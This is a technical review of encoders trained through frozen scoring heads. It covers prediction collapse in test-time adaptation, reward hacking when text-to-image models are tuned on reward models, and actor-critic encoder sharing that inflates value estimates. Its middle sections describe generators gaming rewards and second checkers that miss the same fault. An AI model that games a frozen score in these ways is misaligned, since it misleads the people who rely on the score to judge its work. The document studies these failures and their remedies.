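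Once the same class has the highest probability for every image, low average entropy means the predictions have collapsed onto that class. Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, prove that the class's average probability is then at least e⁻ᴸ, where L is the average entropy. This holds because a prediction's entropy can't be lower than −ln of its largest probability. The class's average probability is therefore at least 90% when the average entropy is 0.1, and at least 99% when it is 0.01.

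Kang and Guo tested models that match images with text descriptions, such as CLIP. Corruption made the image features more alike. Under heavy noise, the average cosine similarity between pairs of features rose from 0.79 to 0.92, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. Tent collapsed on six of the seven models under their stricter definition, which requires one class to take more than half the predictions. When it collapsed on ten-class data, one class took 61% to 96% of the predictions on average, depending on the model. Tent also adapted the text encoder, whose outputs serve as the class weights, so the head was not strictly frozen.

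In *ZeroSiam*, Chen and colleagues observed growing outputs and a single dominant class, which fits this pattern. Longer output vectors make existing answers more certain, and a growing part common to all images makes the answers more alike.

Collapse also tends to be permanent. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) saw the gradients surge as collapse began and then drop almost to zero. A model that is certain about every image has already minimised its loss, so further training on that loss won't undo the collapse.

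### When collapse does not occur

Tent did not collapse when Press and colleagues ran it on 100 million images based on CIFAR-10-C. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) also found no collapse on that dataset, though its stream had only 256 batches. Tent was slightly more accurate when a corruption returned, scoring 74.4% on the first round of Gaussian noise and 76.4% on the second.

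Having only ten classes doesn't explain this, since CLIP collapsed on the same dataset. Kang and Guo found that Tent lowered CLIP's accuracy from 44.7% to 24.0% under noise but raised it from 76.5% to 84.8% under simulated weather. The severity of the corruption also matters. Niu and colleagues' model collapsed under the strongest Gaussian noise but not under a middle level.

The initial imbalance seems to matter most. Entropy minimisation made Nielen and colleagues' tumour classifier miss every tumour at one hospital, but it corrected most of the bias when they moved the classifier to a different hospital. There, the classifier called 62.8% of images normal before adaptation and 52.4% after, against a true share of 49.8%.

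Training can also raise accuracy when the classifier's initial answers are wrong. *The Entropy Enigma* adapted a model only on images it had initially misclassified, under moderate noise, and accuracy on other images rose by 10.5 points, nearly as much as the 12.4 points gained with all images. When Chen and colleagues ran the same test with the strongest corruptions and one image at a time, Tent lowered average accuracy from 29.0% to 21.7%. Tent seems able to use misclassified images when the features still form roughly the right groups, which is more common under moderate noise.

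### Where the remedies stand

Early remedies tried to remove bad training signals. SAR, a method Niu and colleagues proposed in 2023, skips images whose entropy is above a threshold. It also seeks weights where entropy stays low under small changes, so that one bad update does less harm. As a last resort, it restores the original parameters when average entropy, the quantity being minimized, falls so low that the model has probably failed.

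These measures are not enough for long, difficult runs. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, compared methods on the benchmark from *RDumb*. On the hard runs, SAR scored 2.0%, barely above the unadapted model's 1.3%. ROID, which keeps blending the adapted weights with the original ones, reached 12.5%, and adding fixed resets raised its score to 15.4%.

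Lim and colleagues then timed the resets to occur when a batch's predictions were more concentrated than the running average. Resets start with the layers closest to the output, and the method also pulls important weights back towards values learned earlier in the run. With these changes, ROID reached 22.2% on the hard runs and 51.4% on the easy ones. Concentration is a useful warning because it needs no labels and closely tracked the loss of accuracy in their tests. Entropy would be misleading because it keeps improving during a collapse.

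Other recent methods change the loss so that one class can't dominate it. Nielen and colleagues divide each image's entropy by the share of recent predictions that went to its predicted class. If "normal" accounts for 85% of predictions and "tumour" for 15%, each tumour prediction counts nearly six times as much as each normal one. On the hospital data, this method raised balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, from 87.4% without adaptation to 96.5%, with no collapse for any pair of hospitals. Tent averaged 87.9%, but on many pairs its balanced accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing.

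Kang and Guo instead add a term that pulls the average prediction towards an estimate of how common each class is. They derive this estimate from the unadapted model's ranking of the classes. Their full method raised CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 61.2% to 79.5% and prevented collapse in every case where Tent had collapsed. When they used the model's average probabilities as the estimate, accuracy was only 68.0%, because those probabilities already contained the bias that the term is meant to correct.

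The idea that predictions should be individually confident but varied overall is older. Kang and Guo link it to information maximisation, which the 2020 adaptation method SHOT also used. Chen and colleagues' *ZeroSiam* instead compares two versions of each prediction, with a stop-gradient on one.

Collapse is therefore often preventable, but each remedy adds information that the entropy loss lacks. Resets require a trustworthy copy of the original weights, and balancing requires a reasonable estimate of how common each class is. Balancing also becomes less reliable when images arrive sorted by class or one at a time.

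### How far the comparison goes

The entropy of a classifier's output is equally low for certainty about any class, so the class that takes over depends on the data and the starting bias. By contrast, the robot's built-in hazard cost favours low heat values from the first step, so the drift has a direction even without an initial imbalance.

The early gain in accuracy may not carry over to encoders trained through a frozen cost head either. Certainty and correctness are related in a trained classifier, so raising certainty can raise accuracy for a while. But lowering a heater's reported hazard doesn't make the heater easier to recognise, so if the cost is the only loss, there is no obvious reason for the encoder to improve at first.

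An engineer could reset the robot's encoder on a schedule, as RDumb does, but balancing would be harder. It would require knowing how often the robot should encounter each level of hazard, which changes whenever the robot enters a different part of the warehouse. A sudden run of low costs might mean either that the encoder has failed or that the aisle is cool.

These experiments also have no agent, so the classifier's predictions don't affect which image comes next, even if it calls every image a geyser. The warehouse robot's features would affect where it drove, and therefore which observations it trained on next. We can't tell from test-time adaptation whether that feedback would speed up the collapse or expose it sooner.

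## What happens when a text encoder is trained to please a frozen reward model?

A text encoder trained only to raise a frozen reward model's score can reach very high scores while the image generator it feeds makes much the same image for every prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed this in *TextCraftor* when they fine-tuned the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator. Their loss is more like the robot's hazard cost than entropy is, because a reward model's score favours particular outputs from the first step.

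### How the score reaches the encoder

In Stable Diffusion, the text encoder turns a prompt into an embedding, a set of vectors that serve as the features. A second network, the UNet, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, using the embedding at each step. A decoder then turns the result into an image. The text encoder comes from CLIP, whose text and image encoders were trained together to give an image and its caption similar vectors.

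Li and colleagues scored the images with three reward models. One, an aesthetic predictor, rates an image from 1 to 10 without seeing the prompt. The other two, PickScore and HPSv2, estimate how much people would like an image as a response to its prompt. The loss is the negative of the score, so training needs prompts but no example images. With x for the image, c for the embedding and φ for the encoder's weights, the gradient is

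∂L/∂φ = −(∂R/∂x) (∂x/∂c) (∂c/∂φ)

The first factor passes through the reward model and the second through the generator, both of which are frozen. Only the last factor involves weights that training changes. The generator and reward model therefore act together as one frozen head, and the loss is a score loss.

The middle factor is hard to compute because the generator takes 25 steps, and gradients can explode or vanish when they pass through many of them. Li and colleagues got the most balanced results by sending gradients through only five.

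### One reward and no constraint

Li and colleagues got exceptional scores when they trained the text encoder on the aesthetic predictor or PickScore alone, but the image model tended to generate one particular kind of high-scoring image.

This end point is expected for the aesthetic predictor. It scores images without using the prompt, so the same image scores highest for every prompt, just as a cost head with a single lowest point favours constant features. PickScore uses the prompt, so its result needs another explanation.

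Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to reward models trained on too little well-labelled data to judge varied prompts. HPSv2, trained on 798,000 human choices, generalised better than the aesthetic predictor, trained on 176,000 rated images. But the collapse still occurred with PickScore, which was trained on more than half a million examples, so the amount of data is probably not the whole explanation. The evidence consists of sample images and their average scores, with no measure of how often the collapse occurs.

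### The similarity constraint as an anchor

To prevent collapse, Li and colleagues added a reward for similarity between the image and its prompt:

R_CLIP = cos(I(x), T(p))

I is CLIP's frozen image encoder, T is the text encoder being trained, and p is the prompt. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. With this term, none of the three single-reward runs collapsed, and each still improved the score it was trained on.

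Suppose the prompts are "a sloth" and "the Eiffel Tower". If the generator draws the same portrait for both, the image encoder gives both images the same vector. That vector can't closely match both text embeddings while those embeddings remain far apart. The term therefore rewards images that differ when their prompts differ, so it acts as an anchor loss.

The similarity constraint can fail, however, because the encoder being trained produces the text embedding that each image is compared with. If the encoder gave every prompt the same embedding, and the resulting images matched it, the similarity would be perfect. CLIP's original training prevented this by also pushing mismatched images and captions apart, but the constraint only pulls matching pairs together. The encoder probably avoided this failure because it started with well-separated embeddings and was trained with a very small learning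 rate, 10⁻⁶. Comparing each image with the original encoder's embedding of the prompt would fix the problem.

The result also depends on how strongly training weights the constraint. One run, with a weight of 200 on the constraint and 3 on the aesthetic score, reached an aesthetic score of 6.09 and a similarity of 0.295. Changing the weights to 100 and 6 raised the aesthetic score to 7.17 but lowered the similarity to 0.239. The theory of anchor losses predicts this trade-off.

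Training the encoder with more moderate weights and all three rewards raised the average aesthetic score on 1,632 varied prompts from 5.26 to 5.88. Human judges compared pairs of images for quality and match to the prompt, and preferred TextCraftor's image to the original model's in 71.7% of cases. These judgements matter more than the scores because the encoder wasn't trained on them.

### Scores that fell despite the constraint

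The constraint prevented collapse, but training on one reward could still lower another. All the trained encoders in this table used the constraint.

| Reward used in training | Aesthetic score | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.26 | 18.83 | 0.2703 |
| Aesthetic only | 5.52 | 18.96 | 0.2670 |
| PickScore only | 5.27 | 19.02 | 0.2641 |
| HPSv2 only | 5.45 | 18.92 | 0.2800 |
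| All three | 5.88 | 19.16 | 0.2805 |

Training on aesthetics lowered HPSv2 by 0.0033, and training on PickScore lowered it by 0.0062. These drops are about one-third and two-thirds the size of the 0.0097 gain from training directly on HPSv2. The PickScore result is more surprising because PickScore and HPSv2 are both supposed to estimate human preference, yet training the encoder on PickScore raised one score and lowered the other.

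HPSv2 also fell when Li and colleagues used a trained encoder for more of the 25 generation steps. With the encoder active for 10 steps, the aesthetic score was 6.39 and HPSv2 was 0.2847. With it active for all 25, the aesthetic score rose to 6.58 but HPSv2 fell to 0.2722, close to the original model's value. They chose 15 steps as a compromise.

Some evidence suggests that the features kept their meaning. Li and colleagues used their trained encoder to replace one of the two text encoders in SDXL, a larger generator that was not used in the training. The sample images improved. If the embeddings had changed so that they worked only with the original generator, SDXL should have produced worse images.

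### Training the generator instead

Most work on reward gradients changes the generator and leaves the text encoder unchanged. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced DRaFT, which backpropagates a reward through the generation steps into small weight matrices added to the UNet. They also tried adapting the text encoder, but it didn't improve their early results.

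DRaFT raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement-learning method that used only the score's value. Backpropagating through the last generation step worked better than backpropagating through all 50, which made gradients explode. On the HPSv2 benchmark, the one-step version raised the average score from 0.2695 to 0.3467, while the 50-step version reached 0.3033.

With the aesthetic reward, images of 45 kinds of animal first improved and then became nearly identical. Models trained on human-preference scores sometimes drew elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Clark and colleagues also trained the generator to make a frozen classifier label a picture of a mouse as a cat. The generator added cat-like textures but left the animal's shape mostly unchanged. An encoder that feeds a frozen head could learn similar shortcuts.

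Training on one preference score can raise or lower another. HPSv2 rose from 0.2695 to 0.2875 when Clark and colleagues trained the generator on PickScore, but it fell in TextCraftor, which trained the text encoder. The two experiments used different prompts and slightly different base models, so they don't show that training the generator is safer than training the encoder.

*Seedream 2.0* (2025), a report on a production Chinese-English image generator, describes training the generator and its language-model text encoder together by directly raising the scores of several reward models. Its developers credit this joint training with significant improvements in aesthetics and in how well images match prompts.

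### Which remedies work now?

Keeping the trained model close to the original is the best-supported way to prevent collapse. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore to check whether the gains carried over. Shrinking the learned weight changes after training worked better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units during training did not prevent collapse. Rewarding varied images increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could produce overly stylised pictures.

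In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that DRaFT and a related method reached high aesthetic scores, but the images became less varied and matched their prompts less well. Their own method applies the reward gradient to one generation step at a time and uses a KL penalty to penalise departures from the original model at that step. It reached high rewards while preserving more variety. However, according to *GARDO*, such penalties often slow training and hinder exploration.

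Another approach changes where the gradient is computed. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack on a classifier. They nudge the image in the direction that lowers its reward fastest, then compute the gradient at the nudged image, so a reward gain that disappears under a small nudge has less influence on training. They also apply a similar nudge to the generator's weights.

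In one of Kim and Sim's tests, ordinary training on HPSv2 raised that score from 23.57 to 24.93 (on a scale 100 times larger than above) but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With the nudges, HPSv2 reached 32.02 and PickScore reached 21.53. Most of the evidence comes from other reward models, and Kim and Sim acknowledge that their human study, with 17 judges, is too small to be conclusive.

This remedy suits learned heads with sharp, accidental peaks. It would not help with the robot's head, 3h, because nudging the hazard feature leaves the slope at 3, so the encoder would get the same gradient.

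Adding rewards for known faults helps too, provided the new reward can detect them. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with a visible defect such as a duplicated limb. HPS, a human-preference score, scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than guessing, and the best existing model did so in 68%. A detector they built from about 200 examples reached 80%. Adding it to training on HPS raised a separate realism score from 0.45 to 0.58, though the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Their training used only the rewards' values, so this kind of failure can occur without a gradient through the reward model.

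Production teams also retrain the reward models. *Seedream 2.0* describes collecting human preferences on the tuned generator's images, training a new reward model on its failures, and repeating the cycle. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) reports that a similar cycle for a video generator was more stable than updating the reward model continuously. Retraining is the most direct remedy because it corrects the errors that training exploits. However, the head is then frozen only within each round, so this remedy can't be used for a cost that designers intend never to change.

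None of these methods has solved reward hacking. *PAST* (August 2026), a paper on more efficient image generation, still describes it as unresolved in fine-tuned diffusion models. The methods also address different failures, so it makes sense to both limit how far training can move the model and check the reward model against recent outputs.

### Visible images and hidden features

A person can see when an image generator has collapsed. Li and colleagues noticed repeated sloths and chimpanzees in images from a version in which they had also trained the UNet. They traced the animals to the HPSv2 reward and removed them by reducing its weight. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a larger check of 205 failures. Two faults recurred: garbled text and a drift towards photographic realism when the prompt had asked for another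 style. The developers then added a reward to counter both.

The robot's engineer has no such picture to inspect. To tell whether the heater is cooler or the encoder has changed, the engineer would have to compare the hazard feature with something that doesn't depend on the encoder, such as the raw heat reading. HPSv2 could expose a problem in the PickScore run because it scored the finished image. But a second cost head that read the robot's altered features could miss a heater for the same reason as the first.

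A text encoder can also raise its score legitimately, because its features help determine what the generator makes. When judges preferred TextCraftor's images, the encoder had helped produce something better. The robot's encoder only describes the robot's surroundings, so it can't improve its score this way. TextCraftor's gains are therefore weak evidence that training a perception encoder on a cost would help it. The collapse without a constraint is more relevant, because it required only a flexible encoder and a frozen score.

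The constraint that prevented the collapse is also a frozen score, and training can exploit it too. When Clark and colleagues used CLIP similarity as the generator's only reward, similarity kept rising, but image quality deteriorated after many steps. In TextCraftor, the constraint was combined with other rewards, and training started from a well-trained encoder. For the robot, a similar constraint might reward agreement between the hazard feature and a frozen network's output for the thermal image. It would protect the heat information only to the extent that the frozen network could recognise heaters, including those unlike any in its training data.

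## What happens when a policy's loss reaches the encoder it shares with the critic?

When a policy's loss reaches an encoder that the critic also uses, training can raise the estimated value of a situation just by changing how the encoder represents it, even when the agent is already taking the best available action. Reinforcement-learning researchers encountered the resulting instability in agents that learn from images or long histories, and several of their designs now block some or all of the policy's gradient from reaching the encoder. These agents resemble the warehouse robot more closely than image generators do, because they use their features to choose actions.

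An actor-critic agent has two main networks. The actor, π, chooses actions according to a rule called the policy. The critic, Q, estimates the total future reward after a given action in a given situation, counting later rewards slightly less. The two networks often use features from a shared encoder, which saves computation.

The critic learns from a labelled loss. With x for the observation, z = f(x) for the features and a for an action the agent took, the loss is

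½ (Q(z, a) − y)², where y = r + γ Q̄(z′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent received, and γ is a discount factor such as 0.99. The last term uses Q̄, a slowly updated copy of the critic, to estimate the value of the next situation.

The actor learns from a score loss:

−Q(f(x), π(f(x)))

Gradient descent on this loss raises the critic's estimate for the action the actor would choose. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and its successor TD3 use this loss for continuous actions, such as setting a speed. Both are off-policy algorithms, which learn from a store of past experience called a replay buffer.

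### Two paths from the critic to the encoder

The features affect the actor loss in two ways: they determine the action, and they are an input to the critic. The slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the features therefore has two terms:

(∂Q/∂a)(∂π/∂z) + ∂Q/∂z

The first term, the action path, changes the features so that the actor chooses an action with a higher estimated value. The second term, the direct path, changes the features so that the critic gives the same action a higher value.

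Suppose z is the robot's estimate of the clear distance ahead, in metres, and a is its speed. The critic's formula is

Q = 2z − (a − z)²

Open space is valuable, and the best speed equals the clear distance. The actor has already learned to set its speed a to the encoded distance z, so π(z) = z. If the true distance is 1 and the encoder encodes it correctly, then z and a are both 1 and the estimated value is 2.

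The slope of Q with respect to the action is −2(a − z), which is 0, so the action path contributes nothing. The slope along the direct path is 2 + 2(a − z), which is 2. With a step size of 0.1, one update therefore raises z from 1 to 1.2 and the estimated value from 2 to 2.4.

The aisle's length hasn't changed, but the actor now drives at 1.2. The true distance gives that speed a value of 2 − 0.2² = 1.96, slightly less than before. After five steps, z is 2 and the estimated value is 4, while the true value has fallen to 1.

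The action path can be useful when the actor is not yet choosing well. If the robot drove at half the clear distance, the action path would contribute 0.5 and favour features that make it drive faster, which would be a real improvement. As the actor approaches the best action, ∂Q/∂a approaches zero and so does the action path's contribution, but the direct path's contribution need not shrink.

### How real rewards correct the critic

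Unlike a permanently frozen cost head, which is never corrected, the critic stays fixed only while the actor takes its step. In the next critic update, the labelled loss compares the critic's estimate with a target that includes a real reward, so an inflated estimate counts as an error.

The correction can still be incomplete. Suppose the agent trains all its weights on the sum of the two losses, and the action from the replay buffer is the one the actor would choose now. The sum is then ½(Q − y)² − Q, which is lowest when Q = y + 1, so the critic's estimate settles one unit above its target.

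The target also contains an estimate of the next situation's value, so the error compounds. If the reward is 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the true value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With the extra unit at every step, the estimate is 200.

The outcome is different if both losses train the encoder but only the labelled loss trains the critic's own weights. Suppose the critic is Q = 2z + b, training can change b but not the 2, and the target stays fixed. With small, equal step sizes, the estimate settles 0.8 above the target, but z keeps rising while b keeps falling to compensate. An engineer who checked only the critic's estimates would see a small, steady error and could miss the drift in z and b.

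With a permanently frozen head, b can't fall and no labelled loss pulls z back, so the score loss pushes z up at the full rate of 2 throughout training.

The critic's correction is also limited to the situations and actions in the replay buffer, so the critic can overestimate an action the robot has never tried. When the true value is 100 and the reward is 1, about 99% of the target is the critic's own earlier estimate.

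### Blocking the actor's gradient

The best-known test of blocking the actor's gradient is in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). The team used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also rewards the agent for varying its actions, to train agents on six simulated control tasks, such as walking, swinging up a pole and catching a ball in a cup. They trained ten agents per task from different random starts. Each observation was a stack of three consecutive 84×84-pixel colour images.

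SAC did much worse when it learned from images than from exact positions and velocities, scoring 33 rather than 974 on the walking task. Yarats and colleagues therefore added an image-reconstruction loss as an anchor loss.

The encoder was first trained on reconstruction alone, in alternation with the actor and critic, and received no gradient from either. This helped but left a performance gap. When the actor, critic and reconstruction losses all trained the encoder, training became unstable, and the agents did worse than those whose encoders had learned from reconstruction alone.

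The two causes the team identified were random noise in the type of autoencoder they used and the actor's gradient. Blocking that gradient improved results considerably. Their explanation, which matches the direct path, is that updating the shared encoder with the actor loss "also changes the Q-function network inside the objective".

The final method, SAC+AE, uses a noise-free autoencoder. The actor and critic share the convolutional layers, which process the image, but each has its own final encoder layer. Only the critic and reconstruction losses update the shared layers. Excluding the actor's loss slowed learning in the encoder, so the target critic's copy of these layers updates five times as fast as the rest of that network. SAC+AE matched leading methods that learned a model of the environment. *PAMD*, a 2026 paper on visual reinforcement learning, follows this encoder design and updates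 the encoder with the critic's loss and a representation loss.

SAC's theoretical objective should not contain the direct push in the robot example. The actor is trained to match its action probabilities to a distribution proportional to exp(Q/α), where α controls how varied the actions are. Normalising that distribution cancels any part of Q that is the same for every action, including the 2z. Implementations usually omit the normalising term because it doesn't depend on the actor's own weights, but it does depend on a shared encoder's weights, so omitting it brings back the push from 2z.

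The experiment supports blocking the actor's gradient, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the direct path, because the block also removes the action path. The results are curves of the reward the agents earned, so they show better performance with the block but not whether the critic's estimates had been inflated without it.

### Removing only the direct path

Agents with memory use a recurrent network or a transformer to summarise past observations, so an encoder shared by the actor and critic takes a whole history as its input. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) found that a shared recurrent encoder increased the size of the gradients and hindered learning, so they gave the actor and critic separate encoders.

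Two years later, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, re-examined that code and traced the problem mainly to the actor loss. They wrote out the gradients for separate and shared encoders and subtracted one set from the other. Sharing added two terms. One is the direct path:

−(∂Q/∂z)(∂f/∂φ)

where φ stands for the encoder's weights. The other is −∂Q/∂ω, where ω stands for the critic's own weights. It trains the critic to give higher values regardless of the rewards received. Together, these terms produce the one-unit inflation in the earlier calculation, where the sum of the losses trained every weight.

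To remove both terms, Ni and colleagues changed the actor loss to

−Q̄(f̄(x), π(f(x)))

Here the bars mark weights that the actor loss treats as constants. The critic and its copy of the encoder stay fixed, but the gradient can still pass through the critic to the action, then through the actor to the encoder. In the robot example, this gradient is 0 when the speed is already right.

Earlier methods had also blocked the action path by holding the actor's copy of the encoder fixed. In preliminary tests on simulated movement tasks, Ni and colleagues found negligible differences between the two versions. This suggests that most of the benefit of blocking the actor's gradient comes from removing the direct path, at least on those tasks. The evidence is indirect, because their diagnosis rests on the equations and an inspection of the code, and they don't report a test that adds back only the extra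 terms.

*AMAGO* (2023) reached the same solution at about the same time. It trains one transformer with the actor and critic losses together, even though earlier work had repeatedly found this unstable. The key detail is to "carefully detach the critic from the actor loss". *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) uses a recent version, in which both losses still train the shared encoder.

### Higher values without the direct path

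Inflated values don't prove that the direct path is active. *Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control* (Yang and Nguyen, 2021) describes RSAC-Share, a version of SAC in which the actor and two critics share one recurrent network. Only the critics' losses train that network, so the actor's loss can't reach it by either path.

RSAC-Share performed about as well as RSAC, which uses separate networks, and halved the recurrent computation. It was less stable on one pole-balancing task but did better on a task that required the agent to remember a target's position. It also learned higher values than RSAC.

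Yang and Nguyen suggest two reasons. SAC computes its target from the lower of two critics' estimates, because when one critic overrates an action, the other may not. When the critics share features, their errors become more alike, so taking the lower estimate gives less protection. The actor may also find overrated actions more easily when it uses the same features as the critics.

The higher values were compared with other estimates, not with the rewards that followed, so some of them may have been accurate. If they were inflated, the actor could have caused this by choosing actions the critic overrated, without any gradient from its loss reaching the encoder.

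### A result that seems to point the other way

Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025) stabilised a shared encoder by blocking the critic's gradient and letting the actor train the encoder. In *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, they trained TD3 agents with transformers on simulated robots and compared separate transformers for the actor and critic with two shared versions, one "with freezing" and one "without freezing".

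The paper describes the shared versions inconsistently. In its list of set-ups, the version without freezing blocks the critic's gradient, and the version with freezing lets both gradients through. In the figure captions and the discussion of results, the two are reversed, which also fits their names. "With freezing" therefore almost certainly means that the critic's gradient does not reach the shared transformer.

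The frozen version performed about as well as separate transformers. Without freezing, performance collapsed and the gradients became extremely large. Kachaev and colleagues found similar instability when the agents shared a simple feed-forward layer, so the problem isn't specific to transformers. Each comparison used only three training runs.

Whether this contradicts the earlier results depends on the actor loss. The paper doesn't write it out, but reports using a standard TD3 implementation, where the actor loss has the form −Q(z, π(z)). According to a caption, gradients from the critic don't pass through the transformer or the observation encoder in the frozen version. If this also applies during the actor's update, the transformer receives no gradient directly through the critic's input features z, and learns only from the gradient that passes through the action π(z).

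Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.policies* turns gradients off when the critic computes features with a shared encoder, including in the function that supplies the critic's estimate for TD3's actor update. The shared encoder therefore learns only from the policy loss, whose gradient reaches it only through the action.

The paper's practical advice to freeze the transformer "during critic updates" allows another reading. If the block applied only then, the direct path stayed open during the actor's updates, and no labelled loss reached the encoder. Stable training would then be evidence against the idea that the direct path causes the instability. The caption makes the first reading more likely, but not certain.

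On the more likely reading, all the successful arrangements close the direct path:

| Arrangement | Critic's labelled loss trains the encoder | Action path | Direct path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing, in Yarats and colleagues and Kachaev and colleagues | Yes | Open | Open | Unstable |
| SAC+AE and RSAC-Share | Yes | Closed | Closed | Good performance, with some instability on one RSAC-Share task |
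| The loss from Ni and colleagues, and *AMAGO* | Yes | Open | Closed | Workable training with a shared encoder |
| Frozen version in Kachaev and colleagues | No | Open | Probably closed | About as good as separate transformers |

### Interference without a direct path

Kachaev and colleagues explain the instability differently. The actor's loss raises estimated reward while the critic's loss reduces prediction error, and the two may pull the shared features in conflicting directions. This is gradient interference, which can arise whenever two tasks share a network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 overview, describes the same trade-off: if the critic's loss dominates, the features can become good for predicting value but poor for choosing actions, and if the actor's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and destabilise training.

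Interference is harmful even when the actor's loss has no direct path through the critic. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) examines on-policy algorithms, which learn from data that the current policy has just collected. In these algorithms, the critic's estimate enters the actor's loss only as a number, like the reward in REINFORCE, so there is no such path.

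On a benchmark of 16 video games, agents with separate encoders outperformed agents with a shared encoder, even though the shared-encoder agents had four times as many parameters.

Garcin and colleagues explain why with the example of an assembly line inspector who has to accept good parts and reject defective ones. The actor only needs information about whether the current part is defective, while the critic has to predict future reward, which depends on how many parts remain. Features that contain only what the critic needs may not show whether to accept the part, and a small shared encoder may not have the capacity to represent both kinds of information.

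The trained agents followed this pattern. When the actor and critic had separate encoders, the critic's held 35% more information than a shared encoder about which training level the agent was playing, and the actor's held 20% less. The actor's encoder held 23% more information than the shared one about which action the agent took between two consecutive observations, and the critic's held 48% less.

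The critic affected the actor even when they shared no weights. Its estimates changed the policy, which led the agent to collect observations containing more of the information that helps a critic learn. This usually hurt performance. The test-time adaptation experiments lacked this feedback, but the warehouse robot would have it, so separate encoders would not fully isolate the robot's actor from a faulty critic.

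Sharing an encoder can hurt these on-policy agents, so worse performance with a shared encoder doesn't by itself show that the direct path is responsible. The loss from Ni and colleagues provides better evidence because it removes only the terms that raise the critic's estimate without changing the action. The actor and critic still train one encoder, so their tasks can still conflict. If this conflict were the whole problem, removing those terms should not have been enough to fix it. *AMAGO* suggests the same, though it also differs from earlier agents in other ways, such as training every part of the network with one optimiser.

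Value inflation is still only a mathematical prediction. The experiments show that full sharing can destabilize off-policy training and reduce the reward agents earn, and comparing the papers suggests that the direct path is an important cause. But none of the experiments compares the critic's estimates with the rewards that followed, in runs that differ only in whether the direct path is open. That comparison would show whether the critic was overestimating or the features were changing too fast for it to learn.

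Giving the critic its own encoder solves the problem because that encoder can learn from labels. A separate encoder would not be enough for the robot's frozen hazard head, because the score loss could still train that encoder.

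## Do world models let reward reshape their representations?

Most leading world models train their encoders to help predict recorded rewards, but not to make predicted rewards higher. The encoder learns from a labelled reward-prediction loss, while the gradient that favours higher reward updates the policy without reaching the encoder. Aligned Latent Models, a 2022 method, is an exception that comes close to training an encoder through a frozen cost head.

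An agent with a world model can try out actions in imagined sequences, called rollouts, before it acts. Its world model learns from recorded experience, and its policy learns to choose actions for which the model predicts more reward. If the policy's training also changed the encoder, the encoder could learn to raise the predicted reward by representing observations inaccurately.

### Which losses reach the encoder

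*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes DreamerV2, an agent that learns its behaviour entirely from imagined rollouts. Four losses train its encoder. Three train the features to help the model reconstruct the image, predict the recorded reward and predict whether the episode ends. The fourth keeps the features close to what the model predicted before it received the image. The reward loss uses the recorded reward as its label and equals half the squared difference between the predicted and recorded rewards, plus a constant.

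The actor and critic then train on imagined rollouts of 15 steps while the world model stays fixed, so "the actor and value gradients do not affect its representations". In tasks with continuous actions, the actor's gradient runs from the predicted rewards back through the reward head and the imagined features to the actions, but only the actor's weights change. On Atari video games, REINFORCE worked much better than this gradient. With either method, the actor can still find actions that the model overrates, but it can't change how the encoder represents an observation.

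Hafner and colleagues also used 55 Atari games to test how much the encoder needs each training signal. When they blocked the gradient from image reconstruction, performance fell on 51 games and the average score, capped at the human world record for each game, dropped from 0.25 to 0.01. Blocking the reward gradient made 22 games worse, 15 better and 18 about the same, and the average fell only to 0.24. They suggest that features not fitted to past rewards may generalise better to new situations. Reconstruction still has the weakness described earlier. DreamerV2 did poorly on Video Pinball, and they suspect this is because the ball occupies a single pixel.

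MuZero takes nearly the opposite approach, training its encoder without reconstructing anything (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). It predicts the reward, the value and the next move for five steps ahead, and all three losses train the encoder. The features have to support these predictions, but they don't otherwise have to match the true state of the game.

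A policy loss therefore reaches MuZero's encoder, but it is a labelled loss. Before each move, MuZero searches through possible continuations, and the policy head learns to match how often the search tried each move. The reward label is the reward the agent received. The value label is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is several steps of real reward plus the search's estimate of the rest. MuZero matched AlphaZero, which is given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, so reward and value labels can support very good features. But these labels only train the encoder to keep information that helps predict them. If the warehouse robot's recordings never included a penalty for heat, this training would do little to make the encoder represent heaters.

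*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) also leaves out reconstruction but adds a loss for predicting the next features. The encoder learns from that loss and from labelled reward and value losses. The policy network learns to choose actions with high estimated value, and the gradient from this objective updates only the policy network. To plan, the agent samples many action sequences, scores them with the world model and samples again near the best ones, so planning needs no gradient through the reward head.

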